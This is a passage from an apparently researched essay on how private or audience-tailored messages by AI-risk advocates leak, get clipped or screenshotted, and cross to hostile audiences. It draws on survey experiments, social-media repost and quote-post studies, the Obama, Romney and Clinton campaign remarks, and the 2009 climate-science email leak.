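*The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, a Swiss survey experiment with 2,208 participants, compared three ways political information can become public: politicians release it, the law forces them to, or somebody leaks it. The information concerned government communication about groups such as scientists, environmental associations and industry associations. The title indicates that leaks are the problem for trust. This is an argument for an AI company or campaign group to publish a memo first if it expects the memo to get out.

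Partial secrecy can help a government. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments to study information that unnamed officials pass to the public, and argued that such information can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Unlike an advocate whose chat leaks, however, those officials choose what to disclose.

The content of a leaked message can also offend by itself. Hersh and Schaffner found, using fictional candidates, that voters outside a group may penalise an appeal aimed at that group even when the appeal is not secret.

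David Bergman's study of how people use secrets online found that secrets can help people gain status, belonging and power, according to a summary by the Swedish Defence University (2026). A member of a private AI policy group who hints at what "everyone in there" really thinks may be showing off, with no wish to hurt anybody. Advocates who consider only malicious members will underestimate the probability of a leak.

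### Cutting context and putting it back

The messages discussed so far were all heard or read in full. Matthew McGlone, a communication scholar, wrote in 2005 about "contextomy", the practice of quoting words out of context in a way that distorts what the speaker meant. An example would be quoting only "I don't care about souls tonight" from the advocate's answer to the union member.

Video offers more ways to do this. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), which tests how well AI models detect misleading videos, includes an ordinary vlog about a day at work that an editor turned into a story of oppressive overwork. The editor moved the negative scenes to the front and deleted explanations and lighthearted moments. The editor also removed footage of the vlogger finishing the work and spliced in AI clips to suggest that AI did nearly all of it.

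In another of its examples, about a talent show, the model focused on added text that gave a false programme name and year. A clip that merely leaves out the second half of an answer contains no such obvious clue. The benchmark tests detection by machines, so it does not measure how much a misleading edit changes a human viewer's opinion of the speaker.

Research on corrections gives some idea of whether the speaker can repair the damage. Misinformation often keeps influencing people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested in two experiments whether corrections work better when they explain that the misinformation came from deliberate deception or an honest mistake. In the second experiment, they found no evidence that these explanations worked better than simply identifying the information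 as false.

If the finding carries over to clips, an advocate who has been clipped gains little by explaining at length who cut the video and why, and would do better to concentrate on what the full answer was. But those experiments tested corrections of false information about events, whereas a clip uses the speaker's real words to imply something false. Restoring the missing sentence might work better than a denial, because viewers can hear for themselves how it changes the meaning.

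Another weakness of attacking the critic who posted the clip is that the effect may fade. The Macmillan textbook describes the sleeper effect, which Hovland and Weiss first observed in 1951, in which people remember a message but forget where it came from. A viewer may discount a clip today because it comes from the advocate's known enemy, then a month later remember the quotation but not who posted it.

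If the advocate releases more material, it should probably be complete. Nyhan and co-authors (2021) tested documents that contradicted a conspiracy theory. Unredacted documents consistently lowered belief in the theory, while redacted versions had less effect or none. The researchers think readers took the redactions as a sign that somebody was hiding something. Participants already inclined towards conspiracy theories did not respond differently from the rest, which is mildly encouraging for anyone answering a suspicious audience. A longer extract with visible cuts might invite the same suspicion as the redactions did.

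Speakers who said something damaging can also lie about it. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarises survey experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans read about a real political scandal and then one of several replies from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who gave other replies. False denials can work by creating doubt about the story and by rallying core supporters. Few AI researchers have such supporters, and one who depends on a reputation for accuracy would lose far more if the recording later turned up. False denials also hurt honest speakers, because a true claim that a clip is forged sounds the same as a false one.

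None of these experiments tested how a hostile audience reacts to a leaked warning about AI. A direct test could show participants one sentence, such as "I tell conservatives about China because it works", randomly presented as a public post, a leaked message or a clip, and give half of them access to the full conversation. Researchers would need to measure belief in the sentence and trust in the speaker separately, since a leak may raise belief and lower trust. They should also include people from the audience that the speaker originally won over, because much of the harm from a leak depends on how those people react.

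## What platform data show about posts crossing to hostile groups

In the experiments, a researcher showed the message to participants, but on a social platform somebody has to share it with a new audience. Platform data can show who shared it and how long they waited.

A post can leave its first audience as a repost, a quote post or a screenshot. A repost shows the original unchanged to the sharer's followers. Anyone can crop a screenshot, mark it up and upload it to another platform.

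| Route | What survives | What drops away | What the sharer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repost | wording, author, date, link to the original | the author's other posts and the events of the day | nothing |
| Quote post | the same | the same | a comment |
| Screenshot | whatever the picture shows | the link, the replies, any later correction | a caption, highlights, cuts, other posts |

A reader who doubts a repost or quote post can click through to the original and see its context. A screenshot has no link back, as Farris and Nelson (2024) point out in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, so the reader has to search for the original or trust the sharer.

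### How often political posts cross

People mostly share political posts from their own side. *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* (Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues, 2022) started from a random sample of 1.4 million American Twitter users and analysed the roughly 151,000 who could be classed as liberal or conservative from the accounts they followed. Between 2016 and 2019, these users shared posts by politicians, pundits and news outlets about 20.7 million times, and about 93% of those shares were of posts from their own side. Liberals shared about ten posts from their own side for each one from the other side, and conservatives shared about twenty.

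That makes crossing rare per share, but a popular post collects many shares. The figures imply that about 1.7% of all shares are of a post from the other side, with a negative comment attached. At that rate, a post with about 40 shares would have an even chance of drawing at least one such comment, by the formula used earlier for leaks from a room of listeners. But critics pile onto posts that other critics have already found, so most posts probably draw no hostile comment and a few draw hundreds.

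Opponents also read and reply to posts far more than they share them. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of election posts on X (formerly Twitter), covered 1.15 million replies to Democratic posts and labelled 66% as coming from Republicans and 23% from Democrats. Replies to Republican posts came mostly from Republicans, with 29% from Democrats. On both parties' posts, replies from the other party were more toxic than replies from the same party.

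These exchanges rarely become conversations. According to *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), which covered Twitter in nine countries, 8.2% of interactions between users on the same political side went both ways, compared with 2.2% of those between opponents. An advocate who tries to explain a misread post to the people mocking it will usually get no reply.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.0% of posts were toxic in Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, two thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. Many of these communities argue about AI-generated art rather than catastrophe. The study shows that a warning about AI could easily reach a hostile audience, but it did not follow posts from one community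 to another, so it cannot show how often this happens.

### Old posts turned against their authors

Calais Guerra, Souza and colleagues (2017) showed in *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets* that the common research practice of treating a repost as a sign of agreement can be misleading. They collected 20.5 million tweets about Brazilian politics and 103 million about Brazilian football, posted between 2010 and 2016. They concentrated on reposts made with Twitter's own button, which adds no words.

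The researchers first had to work out which camp each user belonged to. They built a network that linked users to the messages they had reposted, and marked the official accounts of politicians, parties and football clubs as starting points. From each starting point, a simulated walker moved at random along the links. At every step it had an 85% chance of jumping back to where it began, so it spent most of its time near that point. The researchers then assigned each user and message to the nearest starting point.

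Calais Guerra and colleagues tested the method on people who put a club or party in their profile name. It placed 91.53% of these people's 13,892 messages in the camp they had declared. The researchers acknowledged that such keen supporters are easier to classify than most people.

Many studies of polarisation compare only two camps, so they cannot show whether people repost rivals more than neutral groups. The football data had twelve camps, one for each of the largest clubs, and the researchers counted clubs from the same state as rivals. Fans who reposted something from outside their own camp generally chose a rival more often than a neutral club. About 65% of the outside posts that Cruzeiro fans reposted came from the camp of Atlético, their only major rival in the state of Minas Gerais. If Cruzeiro fans had reposted the eleven other camps equally, Atlético's share would have been 9%.

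Hostility may not explain all of these reposts. Fans of rival clubs live in the same state and share friends and local news, so some of them surely repost each other for friendly reasons. The timing of the reposts is better evidence of hostility.

People usually repost quickly or not at all. Across all reposts made with the button in the political data, the median delay after the original post was about 14 minutes, but the mean was 29.5 hours because a minority of reposts came extremely late. About 10% of reposts within a camp came more than 16 hours after the original, compared with at least 30% of reposts between camps. Politics and football showed much the same pattern.

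Some posts crossed to hostile groups years after they were written. In August 2010 Michel Temer, Dilma Rousseff's running mate in Brazil's presidential election, posted that she was "displaying confidence and knowledge" in a television appearance. In May 2016 the Senate suspended Rousseff pending an impeachment trial, Temer took over, and Rousseff accused his party of plotting a coup. Her opponents responded by reposting his 2010 compliment.

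Temer's five most reposted messages during the impeachment votes were all old, with the average delay between post and repost ranging from 385 to 2,105 days. The most popular, in which he promised to shout that "Dilma is our President", was reposted 9,669 times. Two of Rousseff's own top five also dated from when the two were on better terms, and in one of them she thanked Temer for his support.

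People reposted these posts without altering them or adding captions. Critics normally have to supply the new context themselves, but here the news had already provided it, so a plain repost was enough to turn praise into ridicule.

Failed predictions are especially easy to reuse. In February 2013, an Atlético account joked that Cruzeiro would have a "great year" of debts and injuries. Cruzeiro went on to win the national league, and about nine months after the joke, Cruzeiro fans' share of its reposts rose from almost none to about 95%. Warnings about AI often include predictions too, and an advocate who names a year for some disaster gives critics a post to share if the year passes without one.

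Critics mostly repost old messages from famous people. Calais Guerra and colleagues called a repost "late" if its delay was at least two standard deviations above the average, or about 22 days in the political data. Verified accounts received 17% of all political reposts but 67% of the late ones. For accounts with at least 100,000 followers, the figures were 23% and 77%. The joke in a late repost depends on readers knowing who the author is and what has happened since. A little-known AI researcher is therefore fairly safe from having old posts used this way, but loses that safety on becoming well known, even for posts written before then.

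A single late repost is weak evidence of hostility. If 7% of reposts cross between camps, as in the American data, and the Brazilian timings apply, about 18% of reposts arriving after 16 hours would come from the other camp. That is more than double the overall rate, but most late reposts would still come from the author's own side. A sudden burst of late reposts is more informative. In the football data, such bursts coincided with events like a championship, when fans dug up rivals' failed predictions.

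The study has two weaknesses. Its evidence that late reposts are hostile comes from reading striking examples, not from labelling a random sample. It also relies on reposts to sort users, so someone who constantly reposts a rival to mock them may end up in the rival's camp. The researchers acknowledged this problem but expected it to affect few users, since most reposts are friendly.

### Quote posts as criticism

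Twitter introduced quote posts in April 2015. In *Quote RTs on Twitter*, Garimella, Weber and De Choudhury (2016) studied how people interacted with 192 prominent accounts in American politics between January and September 2015. Quote posts spread politicians' words further beyond their usual readers than replies did, because fewer of a quoter's followers already followed the politician. Quote posts also drew an average of 2.24 reposts each, compared with 0.21 for replies.

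Paid raters judged that 4.2% of quote posts expressed disagreement with the original post, compared with 28.9% of replies. Among posts containing swearing or words about death, they classed 58% of quote posts and 66% of replies as insults. Garimella and colleagues concluded that quote posts had widened political discussion and made it more civil, but warned that the people using them might be unusual early adopters. The raters often disagreed because they saw only two posts without the rest of the conversation.

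Later studies found that people use quote posts to respond to opponents. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that users added a comment to 6–8% of the posts they shared from their own side and 33–37% of those they shared from the other side. Software classified 63% of the comments on the other side's posts as negative.

That 63% probably overstates the hostility. By the same measure, about half of the comments users attached to posts from their own side were also negative, which seems implausibly high. The software may have misclassified anger about a subject as anger at the post, as when a liberal shares a liberal newspaper's story about corruption with the comment "Disgusting". A more reliable finding is that people were about five times as likely to comment at all when the post came from the other side.

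Garimella and colleagues' raters also judged quote posts from everyone, and most of those posts probably came from supporters. The overall share that disagreed could therefore be small even if many of the opponents' quote posts disagreed.

Roth, St-Onge and Herms (2021), in *Quoting is not Citing*, compared people who reposted a message with people who quoted it on French political Twitter in 2020. They placed users on a left–right scale according to the accounts they followed. Reposters were politically close to the author. Quoters came from further across the spectrum, especially when the author was not a centrist and the post drew many quotes. In one large thread about vaccination, the reposters averaged 0.80 on the right of the scale and the quoters averaged 0.30. Left-leaning users had joined the audience, but the quoters still leaned right on average. Three quarters of quoted posts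 drew only one or two quotes.

How often people quote an account rather than repost it can indicate disapproval. In *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) tracked the Twitter activity of 1,588 verified users of Gettr, a smaller network popular with the American far right. For each account these users mentioned, the researchers calculated a "quote-ratio", the number of users who quoted the account divided by the number who quoted or reposted it. The group mostly reposted Republicans and quoted Democrats. Among prominent accounts, the Republican Senate candidate Herschel Walker had the lowest ratio and the Democratic speaker Nancy Pelosi the highest. Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, Republicans whom the far right disowned, had the highest ratios in their party. The group's tweets were also more toxic when they mentioned accounts with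 high ratios.

An AI advocate could watch for the same shift. If conservatives who used to repost a researcher start quoting that researcher instead, they may have seen a message written for another audience.

Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that users tended to either quote or repost a given account rather than do both. The correlation between quoting and reposting was −0.67 for Joe Biden and −0.60 for Elon Musk. Part of this negative correlation is arithmetic, since anyone who interacted with an account only once must score zero on one of the two counts.

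These findings don't prove that quote posts make a platform less civil, because critics can also reply or take screenshots, and might do so more if the feature disappeared. Bastian's *Quote Tweeting* reviewed more than 30 studies. According to Fediverse Report, it concluded that the evidence conflicts on whether quote posts raise or lower incivility, and that any effect does not seem large.

The social network Mastodon (2025) explained that it had refused to offer quote posts because it had seen people on other platforms use them to take words out of context and to direct harassment. It decided to add them anyway, since their absence kept many people from joining.

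Quoting is commonly used to call out hypocrisy, which bears directly on tailored messages. The Nexus of Privacy's *Social threat modeling and quote boosts on Mastodon* lists "This you?" among the good uses of quoting. The sharer puts those words above an old post that contradicts what its author has just said. The advocate with two incompatible positions on a ban would deserve this treatment, but readers scrolling past may not notice that the one who spoke about dignity and jobs would not.

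### What opponents pass on

The wording of a post may affect whether it reaches hostile groups. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) distinguished antagonising rhetoric from criticism. Antagonising rhetoric presents the target as an enemy or a threat, or treats them with contempt. Criticism objects to what the target thinks or does while accepting their right to take part. "The labs are run by sociopaths" would count as antagonising, and "The labs test too little before release" as criticism.

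Researchers used an AI model to sort more than 17 million German tweets from trending topics between 2021 and 2023. After correcting for the model's errors, they estimated that 32.7% of the tweets were antagonising and 21.1% critical. In a random sample of German tweets covering four of the same months, an average of 18.2% were antagonising and 12.0% critical.

They then calculated an amplification factor, which is the average number of reposts for one type of tweet divided by the average for tweets that were neither antagonising nor critical. It was 1.62 for antagonising tweets and 2.18 for critical ones, so both types were reposted more on average than other tweets, and critical tweets were reposted the most.

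The researchers repeated the calculation for the most active accounts. This table gives the factors for posts by the 1,000 most reposted users that the 1,000 most prolific reposters shared.

| Author's camp | Type of post | Reposters in the same camp | Reposters in the other camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | antagonising | 2.06 | 1.07 |
| Left | critical | 2.17 | 1.51 |
| Right | antagonising | 1.79 | 0.82 |
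| Right | critical | 1.83 | 1.26 |

Within a camp, antagonising posts spread almost as well as critical ones. Between camps, critical posts spread clearly better than neutral ones, while antagonising posts did little better than neutral ones or slightly worse. This suggests that advocates who want opponents to pass a message on are more likely to succeed if they criticise without insulting.

The figures for crossing are based on very few cases, though. Posts from the other camp made up less than 1% of what prolific reposters on the left shared, and 3% of what those on the right shared. Pournaki and Olbrich also identified the camps from patterns of reposting, so crossing was bound to look rare. More importantly, the factors count only reposts. Someone who wants to expose an insulting post is more likely to quote or screenshot it, so the low factors don't mean that insults stay within the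 camp that posted them.

The researchers noticed that the right-wing party AfD was among the most frequent targets of antagonising tweets within the right-leaning camp itself, partly because its supporters were citing attacks on the party to discredit the attackers. Defenders of AI companies may likewise eagerly share a post in which an advocate calls the companies' employees murderers.

A post's reach also depends on who shares it. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, matched American users' survey responses to their posts. Hostile users posted more often and had more friends and followers than other users. A hostile user who shares a post is therefore likely to reach more people than an average user would, and a simple count of crossings doesn't measure that difference.

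### Why people take screenshots

Screenshots leave much less data behind. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) sorts examples from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram by motive. It does not measure how common each motive is, but its examples show that screenshots can do things the platforms' own buttons cannot.

One reason people screenshot posts is to share them on another platform. A link to a tweet shows up on Facebook as little more than a web address, whereas a screenshot shows the whole tweet. Facebook's users are older on average than Instagram's, so a screenshot moved from one to the other reaches a different readership. A joke that an AI researcher wrote for colleagues on X could reach the researcher's parents this way.

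People also take screenshots in case the author deletes a post. The British royal family's account once misspelled the name of Princess Eugenie's fiancé, deleted the post and published a corrected one, but screenshots preserved the mistake. Deletion still limits reposts and quote posts, which need the original, but it also removes evidence an honest author might want, such as the rest of the thread. Someone who deletes a misunderstood post should keep a complete copy, preferably in a public web archive where the author cannot edit it.

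A screenshot can combine several posts, while a quote post normally covers only one. Farris and Nelson describe a screenshot that put two posts by the same user together to show apparently opposite opinions. The invented "Pick one" post about dignity and jobs would work the same way. The sharer chooses both posts and can crop the image to hide that they were written months apart.

Other people take screenshots so they can circle a word or add an arrow, which directs readers to the damaging phrase before they have read the sentence. Still others want to discuss a post without raising its visibility, as a repost or quote post can. A screenshot also does not notify the author, so critics may spend days discussing an advocate who does not know about it and cannot correct them.

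Some screenshots are jokes or forgeries. Free online tools can produce convincing fake posts. Zaki and colleagues describe a fake post in which Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor, appeared to say she would not regret a COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her. She never posted it, but it led to significant harassment. Farris and Nelson describe an earlier tool that checked screenshots against Twitter's records with 83% accuracy. The tool relied on a public data service that Twitter closed in February 2023, and it could not detect edits once the original post was gone.

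### Old data and private chats

That closure limits what researchers can say about crossing. Even the paper by Rasmussen and colleagues, published in November 2026, uses posts from 2019 to 2021, and the newest German posts date from July 2023. Pournaki and Olbrich hope that European Union rules on researcher access will reopen some of the data. Until then, nobody outside the platforms can repeat these measurements on a large scale on today's X.

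Older results may still hold in part. In February 2023, Twitter changed its recommendation system, and views of Elon Musk's posts rose sharply for a few days. Gravino and colleagues found that likes, replies and reposts also rose, but the chance of a view leading to one of these stayed the same. If this is true in general, a new algorithm changes how many opponents see a post more than it changes how each one responds. But this result comes from one very famous account, and it does not cover algorithms that deliberately show people posts that will annoy them.

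Private messages are harder to study than old posts. Zaki and colleagues note that screenshots also travel through WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and similar services, where outsiders cannot track them. A screenshot of an advocate's message may pass through a dozen group chats before anyone posts it publicly, and the public data will show only that last step. If nobody ever posts it publicly, the data will show no leak, even if the people the advocate least wanted to reach have read it.

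## Leaked remarks in political campaigns and climate science

Private chats give researchers little data, but presidential campaigns are well documented. Reporters usually find out how a remark leaked, and pollsters are already interviewing voters when it does. Four remarks from three American campaigns reached the public by very different routes.

| | Obama, "cling to guns" | Romney, "47 percent" | Clinton, "deplorables" | Clinton, paid speeches |
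|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | April 2008 | May 2012 | September 2016 | 2013–14 |
| Intended audience | donors in San Francisco | wealthy donors | donors in New York | banks and trade groups |
| Setting | closed to the press | closed to the press | a few reporters admitted | private |
| Who got it out | a blogger who supported him | a bartender | the invited reporters | WikiLeaks |
| Delay | four days | four months | hours | up to three and a half years |

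### How the four remarks got out

In April 2008, Barack Obama was competing with Hillary Clinton for the Democratic nomination and struggling with working-class voters in Pennsylvania. He told donors in San Francisco that jobs had left Pennsylvania's small towns 25 years earlier, so it was not surprising that people there got bitter and that they "cling to guns or religion". According to Time, Mayhill Fowler, a blogger for the Huffington Post, recorded him. SF Press Club's *Is the donor who taped Obama a journalist?* reports that she had given him $2,250 and held the story for four days because she supported him.

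Clinton's campaign quickly made a television ad in which Pennsylvanians reacted to the remark, and announced it in a press release (2008). The gun lobby's website recirculated the opening of Politico's column *People who cling to guns vote, too* (2008), which argued that Obama's problem was that he "thought he was among friends". Obama told a rally "I didn't say it as well as I should have", but The Washington Times (2008) also quoted him as insisting that everybody knew it was true. By October he had stopped defending the remark and called it his "biggest boneheaded move", as Christianity Today's *Obama calls his 'cling to guns or religion' comments 'boneheaded'* (2008) reported.

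Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate, told donors that 47% of voters would back Obama no matter what because they depended on government and saw themselves as victims. IVN's *Leaked Video Leaves Romney Campaign On Damage Control* (2012) describes a secret recording of a closed-door event in May. The political scientist John Sides identifies the man who filmed it as Scott Prouty. The left-leaning magazine Mother Jones posted the video on 17 September, seven weeks before the election. Romney first said he had put the point inelegantly, but in October he called it completely wrong.

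Obama's campaign turned the video into an ad. In the Museum of the Moving Image's transcript, *47 Percent* (2012), one woman says that making the comments "behind closed doors really shows his character". She took the private setting as a sign that he meant what he said, much as participants in the secrecy experiments gave extra weight to secret documents.

Reporters were in the room with Clinton's permission, so her remark about Donald Trump's supporters was a leak only in the broad sense used here. KPBS's *Hillary Clinton's 'Basket Of Deplorables,' In Full Context Of This Ugly Campaign* (2016) reports that the event was one of only six fundraisers, out of more than 330, that were open to the press. Clinton said that, "to just be grossly generalistic", half of Trump's supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables". She described the other half as people whom the government had let down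 and who deserved empathy. The donors laughed and applauded. She seems to have been speaking to them and not to the reporters, much as Marwick and boyd found that Twitter users write for an imagined audience.

Trump's ad, preserved by the Museum of the Moving Image as *Deplorables* (2016), aired three days later. It kept Clinton's sentence about half his supporters but left out her warning that she was generalising and her description of the second basket. The full quotation only partly helps her, because it also shows her calling some of the people in the first basket "irredeemable", which the ad omitted.

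Clinton said the next day that she regretted the word "half" but kept attacking Trump for prejudice. Her staff sent allies a list of talking points that also leaked, and The New York Times obtained it for *Hillary Clinton Calls Many Trump Backers 'Deplorables,' and G.O.P. Pounces* (2016). Her campaign also released an ad of Trump's insults. *Hotline Presidential Update* (Conlon and Wilcox, 2016) lists it as running in Florida and Nevada from 13 September.

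On 7 October 2016 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, released emails from the account of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. The Intercept's *Excerpts of Hillary Clinton's Paid Speeches to Goldman Sachs Finally Leaked* (2016) reported that one was a memo by her research director, Tony Carrk, who had picked out the most damaging lines from her paid speeches and put them under headings such as "CLINTON ADMITS SHE IS OUT OF TOUCH". DW adds that Carrk had circulated the extracts in January, saying that many policy positions needed "an extra scrub". Her own staff had therefore already selected and labelled the quotations, and her opponents only had to repost them. Any group that collects its riskiest quotations to prepare a defence could have the collection leaked and used against it in the same way.

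One line in the memo was about tailoring messages to different audiences. Clinton had told the National Multi-Housing Council, a trade group, that people get nervous when they watch backroom deals, and The Gazette quotes her conclusion: "So, you need both a public and a private position." Most negotiators would agree, but saying so aloud invites every audience to wonder which position it has been hearing. In a debate two days after the release, Clinton said she had been talking about Abraham Lincoln's methods.

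### What the 2012 polls show

Some commentators declared Romney's campaign dead within hours, and early polls looked bad for him. Goddard (2012), in *Voters React Negatively to Romney's 47% Remarks*, reported a Gallup poll in which 36% said the comments made them less likely to vote for him and 20% said more likely. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of voters thought less of him after watching an excerpt.

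Answers like these are a poor guide to votes, because someone who was never going to vote for Romney can still report being less likely to. In Salon's *Romney likely loser, even without famous video* (2013), Sides presented evidence he had gathered with Lynn Vavreck. In a YouGov poll a few days after the release, 39% called the comments a "serious mistake", but 85% of those people were Democrats, so about 6% of respondents were non-Democrats who thought the mistake serious. Independents were more likely to say it was no mistake at all (44%) than a serious one (26%). In a separate poll of swing voters by Vanderbilt University (2012) and YouGov, 24% said they were less likely to vote for Romney and 20% said they were more likely to.

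The race hardly moved. In Gallup's polls, Obama led by three points the week before the release, two the week after and four the week after that. YouGov's polls were the worst for Romney, with Obama's lead growing from five points to eight in two weeks.

YouGov's data can also show which voters moved, because the company interviewed 45,000 people in December 2011 and then re-interviewed 1,000 of them every week until the election, according to the Center for Politics. Romney had lost five points among people who had favoured him in December, and most of those who left had become undecided rather than switching to Obama. In Good Authority's *The myth of Mitt Romney's 47% comment won't die* (2023), Sides reported that the share of Republicans who were undecided rose from 4% to nearly 12% in the two weeks after the release, then fell to just over 1% in the first poll after the debate on 3 October.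 Stephanie Cutter, Obama's deputy campaign manager, said her side had also seen about 2% of voters leave Romney without joining Obama.

If a third of each week's 1,000 respondents were Republicans, the number of undecided Republicans rose from about 13 to about 40. Chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large, but the numbers are too small to give the exact percentages much weight.

A second study of the same autumn gives a reason to distrust poll swings in general. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, ran a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. After the first debate, which went badly for Obama, his support appeared to fall by six points. When the researchers adjusted for the party each person had named at the start, the fall shrank to two or three points. Most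 of the difference came from Democrats who had stopped answering the poll.

Rothschild and colleagues analysed the debate, not the video, but an embarrassing leak might discourage a candidate's supporters from answering polls, as a bad debate does. Pollsters would then overstate the damage. This effect can't easily explain the undecided Republicans, because a shortage of Republican respondents would not by itself change how the rest answered.

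Sides and Vavreck also checked whether the video had changed Romney's image. Voters rated Obama higher on caring about "people like me", but they had done so since January, and they had rated the Democrat higher in every presidential election from 1984 to 2008. KPBS reports that Obama won 81% of the voters who cared most about this quality, but the older gap could explain that result as well as the video could.

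So the video probably did push some Republicans away from Romney, for 16 days. A temporary loss of 2% does not account for Obama's winning margin of about four points. The leak also brought Romney his worst week of news coverage between May and November, and Sides concedes that nobody can know how he would otherwise have used those weeks. A later biography reports that the leak almost led him to leave the race.

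### Why 2008 and 2016 are harder to judge

There is little evidence about the effect of Obama's remark. In *Does Mitt Romney Need To Shake Off Secret Videos?*, Dave (2012) quotes Sides, who found no "discernible or certainly consequential movement" after Obama's two best-known gaffes of 2008. Clinton won Pennsylvania's primary by nine points, but the margin alone doesn't show that the remark helped her, and Obama carried the state in November.

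Clinton's lead in polling averages shrank only a little faster after her "deplorables" remark on 9 September 2016 than before it, according to Just the Social Facts' *A day to remember?* (2020), a blog post. Many people believe the remark changed history, and the post quotes the writer Charles Murray saying that it might have swung enough votes to elect Trump. Clinton led by 4.1 points on 1 September, 3.2 on 8 September, 1.7 on 15 September and 1.1 on 20 September, after which her lead widened again. The date of the remark does not stand out on the graph. A reader objected in the comments that averages smooth out sudden drops, which is true, though they wouldn't hide a large and lasting one.

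Voters disapproved of Clinton's remark. In ABC News/Washington Post's *Clinton-Trump Race Narrows On the Doorstep of the Debates* (2016), 64% of Americans said it was unfair to describe a large portion of Trump's supporters as prejudiced. Clinton's support stayed at 46% between early and late September, while Trump's rose from 41% to 44%, within the margin of error. Support for the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson fell from 9% to 5%, mostly among Republicans and people who leaned Republican. The remark may have helped bring them back to Trump, but many other things could have too, since Republicans often return to their party's candidate in the autumn.

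The question is nearly impossible to settle because, two days after the remark, Clinton fell ill in public and her campaign disclosed that she had pneumonia. Scripps News reported that when Gallup asked people what they had heard about her that week, the most common word in their answers was "health".

Diane Hessan, a businesswoman who worked for Clinton's campaign, found evidence to the contrary. She collected weekly diary entries from 250 undecided voters in swing states and wrote in The Boston Globe that more of them shifted to Trump on the weekend of 9 September than at any other time. One man told her that his neighbours felt insulted. The group was not a random sample, and Hessan reread her notes after Clinton had lost, looking for a turning point. But undecided voters in swing states were the right people to follow, because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election,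 a shift far too small for a national poll to detect.

There is even less evidence about the effect of the paid speeches. Gallup found that "email" dominated what Americans recalled about Clinton at the end of October, but it had already dominated in most weeks of interviews between July and September because of an older controversy about her private email server. The speeches also competed for attention with a recording, published the same day, of Trump boasting about grabbing women.

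### Slogans, and candidates nobody knows

People kept citing all three fundraiser remarks after any movement in the polls had ended. KPBS says that Obama's "bitter" comment became a mantra for activists in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that grew after he took office, and that it made governing harder for him. In 2023 a book reviewer still blamed Romney's defeat on his remark. Newsweek still expected readers to recognize Clinton's remark in 2024, when it ran the headline *Clinton Never Recovered From 'Deplorables' Comment. Harris Is Avoiding the Same Mistake*. A remark can therefore serve for years as shorthand for what a speaker "really" thinks, even if it doesn't explain the election result.

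The remarks may also have helped their speakers. Jennifer Mercieca, a scholar of political rhetoric, told The New York Times that "deplorables" might get Clinton's supporters to work harder for her, and guessed that this was the aim. Nobody has a figure for the gain or the loss, so the break-even rule can't show whether the remarks were worth the risk.

Voters already knew a great deal about these candidates, and most had party loyalties. In *Can Politicians Say That?*, Gift and Lastra Anadón (2025) instead showed 3,162 Americans short news items about invented candidates for state legislatures. Most of these candidates had made an insensitive remark about some group. Reading about such a remark more than doubled the chance that a respondent would rule out ever voting for the candidate. Respondents reacted most negatively when the remark was about their own group, when the candidate came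 from the other party, and when the remark was recent, planned or part of a pattern.

No type of reply clearly did worst, but politicians who made excuses did somewhat better than those who defended their words or declined to comment. Every participant heard about the remark and knew little else about the politician, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect such a remark would have in a real election. However, an AI researcher whom the public first encounters through a leaked message is in much the same position as the invented candidates, so Romney's polls offer little reassurance.

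Even a remark made in public may reach few voters. YouGov looked at Obama's June 2012 statement that the private sector was "doing fine" and found that people who could identify it had changed their opinion of him no more than people who could not.

### The climate scientists' emails

The closest precedent for experts who warn about AI comes from climate science. In November 2009, shortly before the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, somebody broke into servers at the Climatic Research Unit of the University of East Anglia, in England, and published more than 1,000 emails that scientists had written to one another. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* describes how people who deny climate change searched the emails for the most inflammatory-sounding parts and took them out of context.

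The most famous phrases came from a 1999 email by Phil Jones, a scientist at the unit, who wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Jones was preparing a graph, and the decline was in certain tree-ring measurements, which had stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960. The "trick" was a technique for adding thermometer data to the graph. Among colleagues, the word meant something clever, not dishonest. Critics misread the email as a confession that temperatures were falling.

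Union College's *Climategate Emails Disrupt Public Trust in Climate Change Science* calls the emails rude and dismissive but far from evidence of tampering, and the official inquiries broadly agreed. The main British review, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but it criticised their lack of openness and judged the 1999 graph misleading because they had not explained how they made it. Full context thus cleared the scientists of fraud, though not of all fault. The review reported in July 2010, eight months after the emails came out and long after the Copenhagen conference.

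Surveys disagree about how much damage the leaked emails did. Mother Jones' *Climategate* cites polls by Yale and George Mason universities in which the share of Americans who thought the planet was warming fell from 71% in November 2008 to 57% five weeks after the emails' release. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, analysed surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in both belief in warming and trust in scientists. An earlier working paper with the same title attributed a significant part of these declines to the emails.

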